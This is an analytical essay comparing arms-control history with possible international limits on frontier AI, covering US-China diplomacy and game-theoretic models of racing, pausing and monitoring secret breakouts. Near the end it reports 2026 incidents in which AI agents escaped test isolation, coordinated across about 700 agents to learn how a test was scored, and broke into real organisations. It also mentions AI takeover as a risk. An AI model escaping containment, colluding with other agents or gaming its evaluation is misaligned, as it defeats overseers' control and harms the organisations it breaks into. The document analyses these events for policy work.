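Satellites, by contrast, became harder to regulate by treaty. Early ones did only a few things, and the United States was confident that it could spot a Soviet bomb in orbit, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned such weapons without providing for inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock with it to sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In the first, the Soviet Union kept asking to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections might help verify a ban but would also reveal sensitive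 information about American satellites. Vaynman and Volpe expect military uses of artificial intelligence to be similarly hard to distinguish from peaceful ones and hard to inspect without revealing secrets.

Some caution is needed because the same researchers rated the technologies and judged the outcomes, although they published their criteria. They also count the Biological Weapons Convention as support for their theory, because they expected no workable agreement on biological weapons and regard the convention as flawed, since nobody can properly verify compliance. Their theory explains well why the treaty has no inspections, but not why almost every state joined it.

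### Giving up germs and gas

States might accept a treaty they cannot verify if they do not much want the weapon. Sceptics think most arms control works this way. The National Institute for Public Policy doubts that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. It cites the strategist Colin Gray, who argued in 1992 that states can agree on arms control only when they have little need of it. Testing this claim requires evidence of how much governments valued a weapon before they gave it up.

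Such evidence exists for the United States. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the country would give up biological weapons and keep only defensive research. His officials had concluded that the weapons were slow and unpredictable, and that nuclear weapons already deterred the attacks that biological weapons were meant to deter. The United States therefore already had a substitute, whereas DuPont still had to develop one for CFCs. The United States also stood to gain relative to other countries, because biological weapons are cheap and a ban would help keep a powerful weapon from poorer countries. Nixon kept chemical weapons, which his military advisers considered more useful, for retaliation.

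The germ weapons Nixon gave up had some military potential, since American trials in the 1960s had suggested that they could work over large areas. Nixon also faced protests over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and over the death of thousands of sheep near an army test site in Utah. Officials judged the weapons' military value under political pressure, but that judgement was part of their reasoning before any treaty existed.

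The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and then greatly expanded its own programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed tainted meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 described the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had continued in breach of the treaty.

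Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating too, as the security dilemma would predict. The Soviet violation was enormous but not decisive, because a state can tolerate weak verification of one weapon if another protects it. The United States still had nuclear weapons, so it lost much less by being deceived than it would have by giving up its only deterrent.

Negotiators later tried to add inspections. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would probably miss a hidden programme but might expose commercial secrets and defensive research. Vaynman and Volpe's theory predicts both problems for biotechnology.

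Governments finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, after the Cold War had ended and the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to destroy most of their stocks. It came into force in 1997 with an international inspectorate. Chemical weapons had only narrow military uses, but the civilian chemical industry is vast, and Vaynman and Volpe report that companies therefore pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. The American industry then lobbied for ratification. It didn't make its money from weapons, and it stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out, because the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members, much as the Montreal Protocol does.

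By July 2023 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. Syria joined in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons in its civil war. International investigators found that its air force had dropped sarin and chlorine in 2017. The treaty lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of another, but none has, perhaps because governments fear that others would do the same to them.

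States have complied better with the chemical weapons treaty than they did with the biological weapons treaty in its early years, and inspections probably helped. But the largest holders of chemical weapons had decided to give them up before the treaty existed, while the Soviet Union still wanted biological weapons in 1972. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference is due to inspections.

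### When the need returns

If states give up weapons because they no longer need them, they should want them back when the need returns. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which more than 160 states joined, provides a recent test. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving, and by the end of February 2026 all five had left. Each borders Russia, which never joined. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had shown that minefields could still slow an advancing army, and a small country with a long border has few cheap alternatives. Finland, which joined only in 2012, had destroyed about a million mines.

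These governments left openly, after giving the six months' notice the treaty requires. Many arms treaties allow withdrawal in a similar way. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys arms and environmental treaties, including the main nuclear ones, and finds that none sets conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly set rules for a single state that wants to leave, such as requiring it to explain the extraordinary events that forced it to. Leaving the landmine treaty is also less alarming than leaving most arms treaties, because mines mainly help a defender. By Jervis's reasoning, neighbours therefore have less cause to respond.

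Strategic nuclear weapons are different, because the United States and Russia have never thought they could do without them. But each had thousands and could give some up. START I, signed in 1991, reduced the numbers and required detailed verification. Its successor, START II, never took effect. New START, signed in 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Each could inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year.

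The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and did not resume after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In February 2023 Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency arrangements, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts. President Putin complained that the West wanted to inspect Russian bomber bases while helping Ukraine to attack them. Sincere or not, his complaint illustrates Coe and Vaynman's trade-off.

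New START expired in February 2026. Russia had offered to keep the treaty's main limits temporarily, but the United States said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

Adding a third country makes equal limits much harder to design. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and the American and Russian arsenals at more than 5,000 each. China says the other two should make large cuts before asking it to accept limits. The Kremlin wants British and French weapons to count, as VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reports. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, warns that an American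 force large enough to deter one of two nuclear peers may be too small to deter the other. If the United States wanted as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia insisted on as many as the United States, both demands could be met only if China had none.

The leaders of the three countries met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no date for it and announced no negotiations on limits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The old limits lapsed because Washington reassessed what it needed as China's arsenal grew, and because the war in Ukraine destroyed much of the remaining willingness to bargain. A lack of verification does not explain the lapse, since satellites can still count missile silos.

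### Do governments think some weapons are wrong?

Another explanation is that governments reject certain weapons because they consider them wrong, or fear that others will condemn them. The political scientist Richard Price argued this for poison gas in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). States banned gas shells at a conference in The Hague in 1899, before gas had become an important weapon. Armies broke the ban in the First World War, but the ban gave critics a rule to appeal to. Price points out that armies accept many other cruel weapons, so cruelty alone can't explain why gas is treated differently.

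In the Second World War, the main armies in Europe kept large stocks of gas but did not use them on the battlefield. A taboo could explain this, but so could fear of retaliation. Italy had used gas in 1935 and 1936 against Ethiopia, which could not retaliate with gas. Price suggests that the rule against gas then protected only peoples whom Europeans considered civilised. That may be true, but fear of retaliation explains both cases more simply.

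His 1998 article on landmines is more convincing. Campaigners collected evidence of injuries to civilians, linked mines to the existing rule against indiscriminate weapons, and made governments justify keeping them. Mines had not suddenly become less useful in 1997, so military need does not explain why so many governments gave them up that year.

Nina Tannenwald (1999) made a similar argument about nuclear weapons. The United States did not use them in Korea, Vietnam or the 1991 Gulf War, although its opponents had none. She found that officials increasingly treated nuclear use as unthinkable. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) questioned how strongly the public shares this view. In their survey experiments, many Americans backed a nuclear strike when it seemed more likely to succeed than a conventional one.

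The taboo Tannenwald describes is also against using nuclear weapons, not building them, and the superpowers built tens of thousands while it was growing. At Shenzhen, the three leaders repeated that nobody should ever fight a nuclear war, but did not agree to any limits.

Nixon's 1969 decision helps to separate the two explanations, stigma and military usefulness. The stigma against gas was older and better known than the one against germs, so a government that followed norms should have given up chemical weapons at least as readily. Nixon instead gave up biological weapons, which his officials thought less useful. The Soviet Union then broke the biological treaty for years, while hiding the programme and lying about the anthrax leak. Syria also denied its chemical attacks. Stigma evidently gave both governments a reason to lie, but it did not stop them from developing or using these weapons.

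The landmine withdrawals also count against norms as the main explanation, because the five countries had accepted the norm and gave it up once they felt threatened. Norway borders Russia too but stayed in the treaty, and its government argued that leaving would weaken the stigma against mines. The norm may explain why Norway stayed, but Norway may also have needed mines less, because its border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long, while Finland's is more than 1,300.

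## Frontier AI: which states would want limits and who could lead

A treaty on frontier AI would cost some states more than others, as the landmine treaty did, and how much it cost them would depend on what it limited:

- **A cap on training** would limit the computing power that developers may use to build new models.
- **A ban on superintelligence** would forbid AI systems that far surpass people in every field. Nobody is known to have built one.
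- **Safety rules** would let development continue but require, for example, tests before release, reports of serious incidents or human control over weapons.

The burden of a cap on computing power would come soonest and fall mostly on two countries. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. If each country could keep no more than China has now, the United States would lose four-fifths of its computing power and China would lose none. If each gave up half, the United States would still have five times as much as China. The two governments would probably disagree about which rule was fair, as the United States, Russia and China do about limits on warheads.

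A ban on superintelligence would not take any current product off the market. But nobody knows which training run would produce one, so a ban would have to set its limit below that level, and would then work much like a cap.

The main burden of safety rules is delay. Under a voluntary American scheme in place since June 2026, developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before release. Suppose this delayed each release by 30 days, and American companies were six months ahead of Chinese ones. The Americans would lose a sixth of their lead if only they waited, but none of it if the Chinese companies waited too. The burden of a rule depends on whether competitors also have to follow it, as with Genovese's exporters.

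### What the leading states would give up

In November 2026, President Trump said he was open to "reasonable" AI regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. But a cap on training would waste only part of this investment, because the companies could keep running existing models in their new data centres.

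China spends less but is also heavily committed. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London institute Chatham House, cites a forecast that China's AI investment would reach $98 billion in 2025, up 48 per cent in a year.

The US and Chinese militaries also want the technology. In September the US Secretary of War announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. The analyst Kitsch Liao says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents.

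The largest military cost is speculative. Some people expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of mental work, to give whoever controls it first a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate all other countries. On this view, a state that slows down while its rival does not could lose its independence. Trump put it more briefly: "whoever wins SI wins." (His administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, whatever its level of ability.)

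Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that winning the race to AGI would let a country dominate its rivals completely, and argue that racing endangers the likely winner too. Racing leaves less time for safety work, and a rival that expects to be dominated might start a war to prevent it. If they are right, each country would lose far less under a limit that both kept than its leaders seem to believe. But governments act on what they believe they would lose, and American officials say they must stay ahead.

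### A vulnerability that can justify racing

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta used differences in vulnerability to explain why states took different positions. This explanation is hard to apply to the most serious AI risk, which is that developers lose control of a system that then takes power from humans. People in every country would suffer, including countries that had built no such systems. Every state therefore has a reason to want limits, but vulnerability cannot explain why one wants them more than another. The cost of limits would then account for most of the differences in states' positions.

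Countries vary in their exposure to AI misuse. One that runs its banks, hospitals and power stations over computer networks has more to lose from AI-assisted hacking, but may also have more people who can repair the damage. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that someone could misuse a model built in either San Francisco or Shenzhen to cause catastrophic harm anywhere. The US and Chinese governments both worry about terrorists and criminal gangs, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

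This kind of vulnerability does not always make a government want limits, because a country may hope to protect itself from hostile AI by building better AI. Making more CFCs could not protect any country from ozone loss. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blames Chinese models for AI-based attacks and says the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. The 1994 theory does not account for states that respond to a threat by doing more of the activity that causes it.

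### Placing the states in the table

These ratings compare the states with one another, as Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's did. All are judgements, but the cost ratings are based on better evidence than the vulnerability ratings.

| | Cost of a training cap | Cost of safety rules | Vulnerability | Type, for a training cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | High | Medium | High | Intermediate |
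| **China** | High | Medium | High | Intermediate |
| **European Union** | Low to medium | Low | High | Pusher |
| **States without frontier developers** | Low | Low | Unclear | Bystander or pusher |

The United States and China have the most computing power and would lose the most from a cap. Both depend heavily on digital systems. China might find safety rules more burdensome than the table suggests if they came with inspections. Chatham House says China cannot accept outside access to its companies' confidential model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and training processes.

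The European Union has few frontier companies and makes few semiconductors, so a cap would restrict it little now. It also already has an AI law, and shared rules would put the same burden on its competitors. Both are reasons for it to push for limits, and at a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026 it warned against a race to the bottom. But it has postponed its law's requirements for high-risk systems by 16 months. Earlier, France and Germany successfully lobbied for weaker requirements on the large models that other products build on, because they feared for their competitiveness. Governments that hope to have frontier companies one day may weigh the loss of that chance against the benefits of a cap, which would make the European Union more of an intermediate.

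Under limits on frontier AI, states without frontier developers would lose no industry of their own, though they would wait longer for better models. Among these states, a rich country with digital banks is far more exposed to AI's risks than a poor one where many people are offline. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN received before the Geneva meeting, governments ranked building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The ranking includes governments with frontier developers, but it suggests that many governments fear being left behind more than they fear the technology.

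A better test would need a measure of vulnerability that does not depend on what governments say. Skin cancer rates provided one for ozone depletion. No comparable measure exists for loss of control over AI, and President Xi's requests to keep AI under human control cannot serve as one because they are government statements.

### Evidence that could move a government

Experts disagree about how powerful AI will become, and a government's view on this affects both how costly it expects a cap to be and how vulnerable it thinks it is. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise productivity by only about 0.5 per cent over ten years. A government that believes him would expect a cap to cost little and prevent little harm, which makes it a bystander. The heads of several AI companies have predicted human-level systems within a few years. A government that believes them would expect enormous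 benefits and enormous danger from AI, which makes it an intermediate. News of faster progress alone would turn a bystander into an intermediate, but not into a pusher. To become a pusher, a government would need evidence that the danger is greater or the benefits smaller than it had thought.

A rough calculation like Sunstein's shows how much depends on disputed probabilities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a risk catastrophic if the event would kill at least 100 million people or be comparably bad. If 100 million deaths were spread evenly across the world, about 4 million would be American. Were officials to value each life at $10 million, the event would cost the United States $40 trillion. A limit that cost the country $1 trillion would then be worthwhile only if it cut the probability of the event by more than 2.5 percentage points. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within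 a few points. For ozone, the expected benefits were so much larger than the costs that the estimates could have been badly wrong without changing the conclusion.

In 2026 governments received some direct evidence about the control of AI. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3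 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

These incidents are good evidence that leading companies cannot reliably contain their own agents. They are weaker evidence about whether AI could take power from humans, since the agents were in tests of hacking and the damage was far from catastrophic. The incidents may also have increased what states expect to lose by accepting limits. An intelligence agency could deliberately use a system that can break into a company by accident, so some officials might be interested in the same report that alarms others.

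Wilkinson and colleagues argue that strong international governance may become possible only when a crisis makes the harm from inaction too great for governments and companies to ignore. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the 2007–08 financial crisis led to stricter rules for banks. They therefore want governments to draft treaties and agree on emergency powers before such a crisis.

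The argument fits much of the history, but the examples are crises that did produce rules. The paper's own account of COVID-19 shows that a disaster can also leave governments divided. The Montreal Protocol suggests that a frightening warning is sometimes enough, since governments signed it two years after the ozone hole was reported and long before most of the expected cancers could appear. Waiting for a crisis is also a poor plan if the crisis is a permanent loss of control, because there might be nobody left who could negotiate.

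### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The United States relies on voluntary measures for AI companies. The June order that created the 30-day scheme expressly rules out compulsory licences. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and it does not bind any state. Governments might still learn from it which controls companies find tolerable, which would help them estimate the cost of safety rules.

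The United States and China have discussed AI but agreed on little. They held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls this the most significant advance in an otherwise modest record. The official talks stopped for more than two years after Geneva, and resumed once Trump and Xi had met in Beijing in May 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the September round as candid and constructive.

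On 24 September, the day of a summit in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). During his visit, Xi called for safeguards that would keep AI under human control (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The White House then announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026) and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

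Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent listed the dialogue's aims in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*: preventing misunderstandings, sharing good ways of testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and setting up a direct line for serious incidents. He did not list a cap on development. After the meeting, he said the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement.

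Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because superintelligence "may be too super", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He gave no details. On the same trip he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", which is probably why it was possible. Neither president much wanted to let a machine start a major operation without him, so by Downs and colleagues' reasoning the promise may require almost no change in behaviour. It could still matter in a war, when commanders under pressure might rely on a machine's recommendation.

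The move from "exactly where it is" to "joint guardrails" took two months, and several events could explain it. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft's users worldwide and halted American air travel, disrupting more than 18,000 flights. The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026) reports that cybersecurity experts thought companies had probably caused the outages by rushing to repair the kind of flaws that AI tools now expose. The government's top intelligence official blamed maintenance and technical changes and denied there had been a coordinated attack. Earlier that month, Democrats had won both chambers of Congress after a campaign in which voters of both parties objected to unlimited building of data centres. As Aklin and Mildenberger would expect, domestic politics may have influenced the president as much as any new fear of AI.

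### Leading alone or together

The United States has more power over AI than it had over CFCs, but it could not protect people by restraining only itself. If it froze its computing power at five times China's level and China's doubled every year, China would catch up in about two years and four months. As with ozone, acting alone would mostly gain time. The United States could use that time to persuade other countries, but only if it wanted limits, and in late 2026 it was asking for the freedom to stay ahead. In the 1920s, too, it had the power to lead but little wish to.

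China wants a leading role too, mainly in spreading the technology. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization. A few weeks earlier, the United States had persuaded 34 other countries to join a statement in favour of growth. If one power pressed a country to accept limits, that country could turn to the other for chips or models. Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers solved this problem for nuclear weapons by working together.

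Together the two countries have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so an agreement between them would cover nearly all frontier training. The nuclear precedent is less encouraging, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the superpowers keep their weapons while they restrained everybody else. A cap on training would instead restrain the two leaders and leave most other countries free to continue. Joint rules to keep dangerous abilities away from terrorists and criminals would be more like the nuclear bargain, and both governments say they want this.

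Even that would conflict with part of China's strategy. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Beijing is courting other countries with open-source AI. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the model, and the release can't be reversed. To keep its best models from people who would misuse them, China would have to give up some influence abroad.

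Others could supply ideas or terms, as scientists and Micronesia did for the ozone treaty. The co-chairs of the UN's 40-member scientific panel refused to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise its evidence. Their refusal may protect the panel's credibility with both powers, but it means somebody else must draft a proposal simple enough for ministers to remember.

### Chips as leverage

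American control over advanced chips is the closest equivalent to the Montreal Protocol's trade ban. Developers train frontier models on chips that China cannot yet match. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent says the most advanced chip China may buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions, including those on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

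If the aim were a treaty, these controls could help by slowing countries that stay outside it and rewarding those that join with access to chips. That access might appeal to states without frontier developers, since their governments most want capacity. Guaranteed computing time could give them a reason to join, as the Multilateral Fund did for countries that had to give up CFCs.

The Montreal Protocol spared outsiders that kept to its limits from its trade restrictions. American officials do not appear to have made China a similar offer of better chips in return for accepting limits on AI, and they describe their export controls as a way to stay ahead. Without such an offer, China gains nothing from the United States by slowing down. Chinese officials also have reason to suspect that a cap proposed by Washington would, like the controls, be meant to keep China in second place.

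States that distrust each other can still reach some agreements. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues for practical cooperation alongside competition in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). The United States and the Soviet Union also distrusted each other when they agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles. But that agreement removed weapons on both sides, whereas the chip controls restrict only China.

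The leverage may not last, either. American pressure did not stop France from building a bomb, and China is now building its own chip industry. Bessent thinks that industry is probably many years behind, but he also says Chinese companies are ordering few H200s. Trump has acknowledged that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves." An offer of American chips would therefore be worth more to China now than after its own factories catch up.

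## Frontier AI: whether a limit could enforce itself

If the United States and China agreed to limit frontier AI, no outside authority could enforce the agreement. Each would keep it only while it preferred mutual restraint to a race and expected to notice in time if the other cheated. In 2026 researchers published at least three models of when those conditions would hold.

### When racing endangers the racer

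*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose once between racing towards superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. A state that wins safely gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser benefits just as much) to 1 (the winner takes everything). Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. If that happens, both states lose *C*. A winner that paused runs no such risk.

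Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and a state that races against a paused rival wins 82 per cent of the time. The formulas in the paper then give each state these expected payoffs:

| | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both pause** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **It races, rival pauses** | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| **It pauses, rival races** | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
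| **Both race** | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 1, a catastrophe is as bad as a safe victory is good, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

When *C* is 4, a state that races against a paused rival still usually wins, but its payoff falls from 0.50 to 0.20 because it would suffer from the catastrophe too. This is a coordination game. Neither state wants to break a mutual pause, but a state that expects its rival to race will also race, because pausing alone is still slightly worse than joining a race. When *C* is 10, each state prefers to pause even if the other races.

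The size of *C* at which a state will pause alongside a paused rival is

$$C \ge \frac{W}{0.15}\,(1-p)\left(1-e^{-B}\right) - 1$$

where *p* is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and *B* measures how much racing improves that chance. In the example *p* is 0.5 and *B* is 1.5, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game when *C* reaches about 1.6. By a similar formula, each state will pause regardless of its rival once *C* reaches about 8.9. If the loser could count on 30 per cent of the prize, these two figures would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A believable promise to share the benefits of AI would therefore make a pause easier to agree.

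The formula also shows why a state that is behind must fear catastrophe more before it will pause, since its *p* is low. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. Both race if *C* is below about 1.4, and both pause if it is above about 3.6. In between, the leader pauses and the follower races, because the leader's pause gives the follower its only good chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion".

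Uncertainty also favours a pause in the paper's model. Doubling the measure of uncertainty in the first example lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. The paper describes this measure as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formulas one of the two states always builds it, and more uncertainty only makes the winner depend more on luck. Two states that pause in this model still end up with superintelligence, and it is perfectly safe. A real pause that removed only part of the danger would be worth less to both.

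The authors argue that governments' estimate of *C* is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that several countries then set up. This evidence shows growing concern, but most dates from 2023 and 2024, and none shows how leaders weigh a catastrophe against a victory. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The model is still useful to people who disagree with the authors, because it shows which belief would have to change.

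### When capabilities outrun safety

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study an ongoing competition between two firms that care only about profit, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can change its speed of development at any moment, anywhere from a standstill to full speed. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate that the firms do not control. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when either firm's AI is more capable than this knowledge can handle.

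Suppose, with invented figures, that developing at full speed raises a firm's profits by 20 per cent a year, that a rival doing the same lowers them by 10 per cent, and that safety improves at half of full speed. The firms can race at full speed, or they can pace themselves by staying level with safety. If both race, each firm's profits grow by 10 per cent a year. If both pace, they grow by 5 per cent. The result depends on the yearly risk of disaster above the safe level:

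- **Below 5 per cent**, the firms cannot sustain pacing. The faster growth is worth the risk even to a firm that knows its rival will race too.
- **Between 5 and 10 per cent**, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms prefer pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race.
- **Above 10 per cent**, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is.

The upper limit is 10 per cent because a firm that slows to the pace of safety while its rival races gives up 10 percentage points of growth a year. Slowing down also protects the firm only until its rival overtakes it, because the danger depends on the more capable of the two.

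If safety improved at 80 per cent of full speed, the two limits would fall to 2 and 4 per cent. Firms are more willing to hold back when safety improves quickly, because they give up less growth by staying level with it. But if the leading firm is already far beyond the safe level, it keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and facing too much risk in the meantime. An agreement that would have held early on may therefore fail if the firms make it late.

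A firm usually knows what its own unreleased models can do before its rival does. Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming that each firm sees the other's progress only after a fixed delay. During that delay, a firm that breaks an agreement to pace can race unnoticed and build a lead that it keeps after its rival responds. If the firms in the example discount future profits by 15 per cent a year and the yearly risk is 5.5 per cent, they can sustain pacing only if the delay is no more than about a year. At a risk of 7 per cent, they can tolerate a delay of about 4.7 years. At a risk below 5 per cent, they cannot sustain pacing however short the delay, and at 10 per cent or more the length of the delay does not matter. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the delay, and that firms might gain by committing to such scrutiny.

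The model's payoffs are profits, but a government would count the deaths in a disaster too, which favours pacing, and might fear military defeat, which favours racing. The model also assumes that both players know where the safe level is, which nobody knows for AI.

### A pause that gets harder to keep

Gan looks at how long a pause could last. In his example, one country leads another by six months. Both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research and keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months.

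If the follower secretly resumed development on the first day of the pause, it would take 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen systems. That is twice its lag, because the follower had been making about four-fifths of its progress by learning from the leader, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. A secret project that started a year into the pause would have more computers and take only 8.6 months, and one that started after two years would take 5.7 months. The visible gap between the two countries would stay the same throughout the pause, but the leader would have less time to discover a secret project and respond with each month that passed.

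For the agreement to hold, monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating. In the example each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that breaks out without an answer gets 3.2, and one that is caught in time gets 1, because its rival starts racing too. If *q* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth

$$1 \times q + 3.2 \times (1-q)$$

This is no more than 2.5 if *q* is at least about 32 per cent. Monitoring also has to be affordable. Neither country will spend more on it than the 1.5 it gains from a mutual pause over a race. The less time a secret project needs, the more intensive the monitoring must be to keep *q* at 32 per cent:

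| Months into the pause | 0 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Months a secret project needs** | 12.0 | 8.6 | 7.1 | 5.7 |
| **Cost of enough monitoring** | 0.86 | 1.20 | 1.46 | 1.80 |
| **Most that each country will pay** | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The cost of monitoring reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months, when a secret project would take 6.9 months. From then on, the countries could still deter cheating, but each would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

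Gan then changes the terms one at a time. If the agreement also commits both countries to the same safety research, and inspectors verify it, the risk of catastrophe under a three-year pause falls by about a third in his simulation. This makes pausing more valuable and cheating less tempting, so the agreement can last until month 25.5. If instead monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8. The example stops applying at that point because the planned 36-month pause would end before a new secret project could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries can't make an agreement. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after an alarm, the agreement can last 10.9 months instead of the original 18.9.

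These figures illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. Gan says that no evidence guides his figures for how much countries value survival and control, and he takes several others from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. In that scenario, development at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, a much higher risk than he uses to calculate the payoffs. When he uses the scenario's risks instead, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. At first, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to cheating, so its threat to do so is not credible. Safety research during the pause later makes a race survivable, and the threat becomes credible. If he lowers the 75 per cent to 25 per cent, the agreement fails almost immediately because the countries gain too little from it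 to justify monitoring.

In the first model, a greater fear of catastrophe always made a pause easier to keep. But fear also weakens the threat to resume racing, and some agreements depend on that threat.

Deterrence in the example is also weaker than it sounds. A 32 per cent chance of being caught deters a government that weighs the odds as the model assumes, but one that cheated anyway, through miscalculation or desperation, would succeed about two times in three. Catching nine cheats out of ten would cost 5.2 on the first day, more than three times what either country would accept.

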